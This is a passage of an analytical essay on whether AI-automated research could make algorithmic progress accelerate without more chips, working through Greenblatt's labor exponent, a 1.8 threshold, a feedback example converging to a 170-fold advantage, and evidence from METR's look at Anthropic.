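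Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster and more skilled ones. Let s be the percentage by which research labor grows when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. In Greenblatt's formula, labor has an exponent of 0.55, so that 1 percent gain raises total research input by 0.55 × s percent.

Ideas also get harder to find. If *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is about right, each 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the research input needed for the next one by about 1 percent. Progress then speeds up without more compute only if

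0.55 × s > 1

which means that s must be greater than about 1.8. If s is exactly 1.8, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If it is lower, progress gradually slows unless the supply of chips keeps growing.

It is hard to say whether AI meets this condition. With s at 1.8, a tenfold improvement in algorithms has to increase research labor about 66-fold. Greenblatt guessed that a tenfold gain in effective compute would allow three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast, which would multiply labor by 3.75. The copies' greater research ability would have to supply the remaining factor of about 18. Greenblatt expected each copy to be about 1.2 standard deviations better, but nobody has measured how much that would increase research labor.

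If experiments needed no compute, the exponent on labor would be 1, and a tenfold increase in labor would be enough. Better researchers would then have to contribute a factor of only 2.7. So the requirement can be fairly modest or very demanding, depending on how important compute is for experiments.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. Suppose s is 1 and the project's larger training run gives it ten times the baseline's effective compute. The better model supplies ten times the research labor, which eventually makes the project's algorithms about 3.5 times as efficient as the baseline's. Those algorithms increase research labor again, which brings a further twofold gain in efficiency, then a gain of about 1.5-fold, and so on. The project's total advantage in effective compute approaches a limit of 170-fold.

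That doesn't multiply the lead in months by the same amount, because the baseline's own improvements go through the same feedback. The feedback also takes time, since researchers have to find each round of improvements and train models that use them. But it would make a tenfold jump raise capability much more than scaling laws alone predict.

The fixed exponents are the most doubtful part of these calculations. They imply that a company could always make up for a shortage of experiments with enough labor. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, labor can't fully replace experiments, so once AI has made labor plentiful, adding more contributes almost nothing and the supply of chips limits progress.

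Anthropic's experience gives some support to each side. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Tadepalli suggests that experiment compute hasn't become a bottleneck because Anthropic can keep buying more. If so, the company's progress doesn't show that feedback can continue without new chips. One researcher METR interviewed, quoted in Barlark's summary, called ideas and compute the only remaining bottlenecks.

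AI might also reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better. A good researcher can reject a poor idea without testing it, or learn from a small run what others learn from a large one. This has limits, because small tests don't reliably show what will work in a large run.

Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the feedback stays strong as ideas get harder to find and experiments get larger. A few more quarters of data from Anthropic would help test this, especially if the company reported its research compute. If progress kept accelerating while research compute grew no faster than before, the case for self-sustaining feedback would be much stronger. If progress accelerated only when research compute grew faster, a national project's chips would matter more than its first model.
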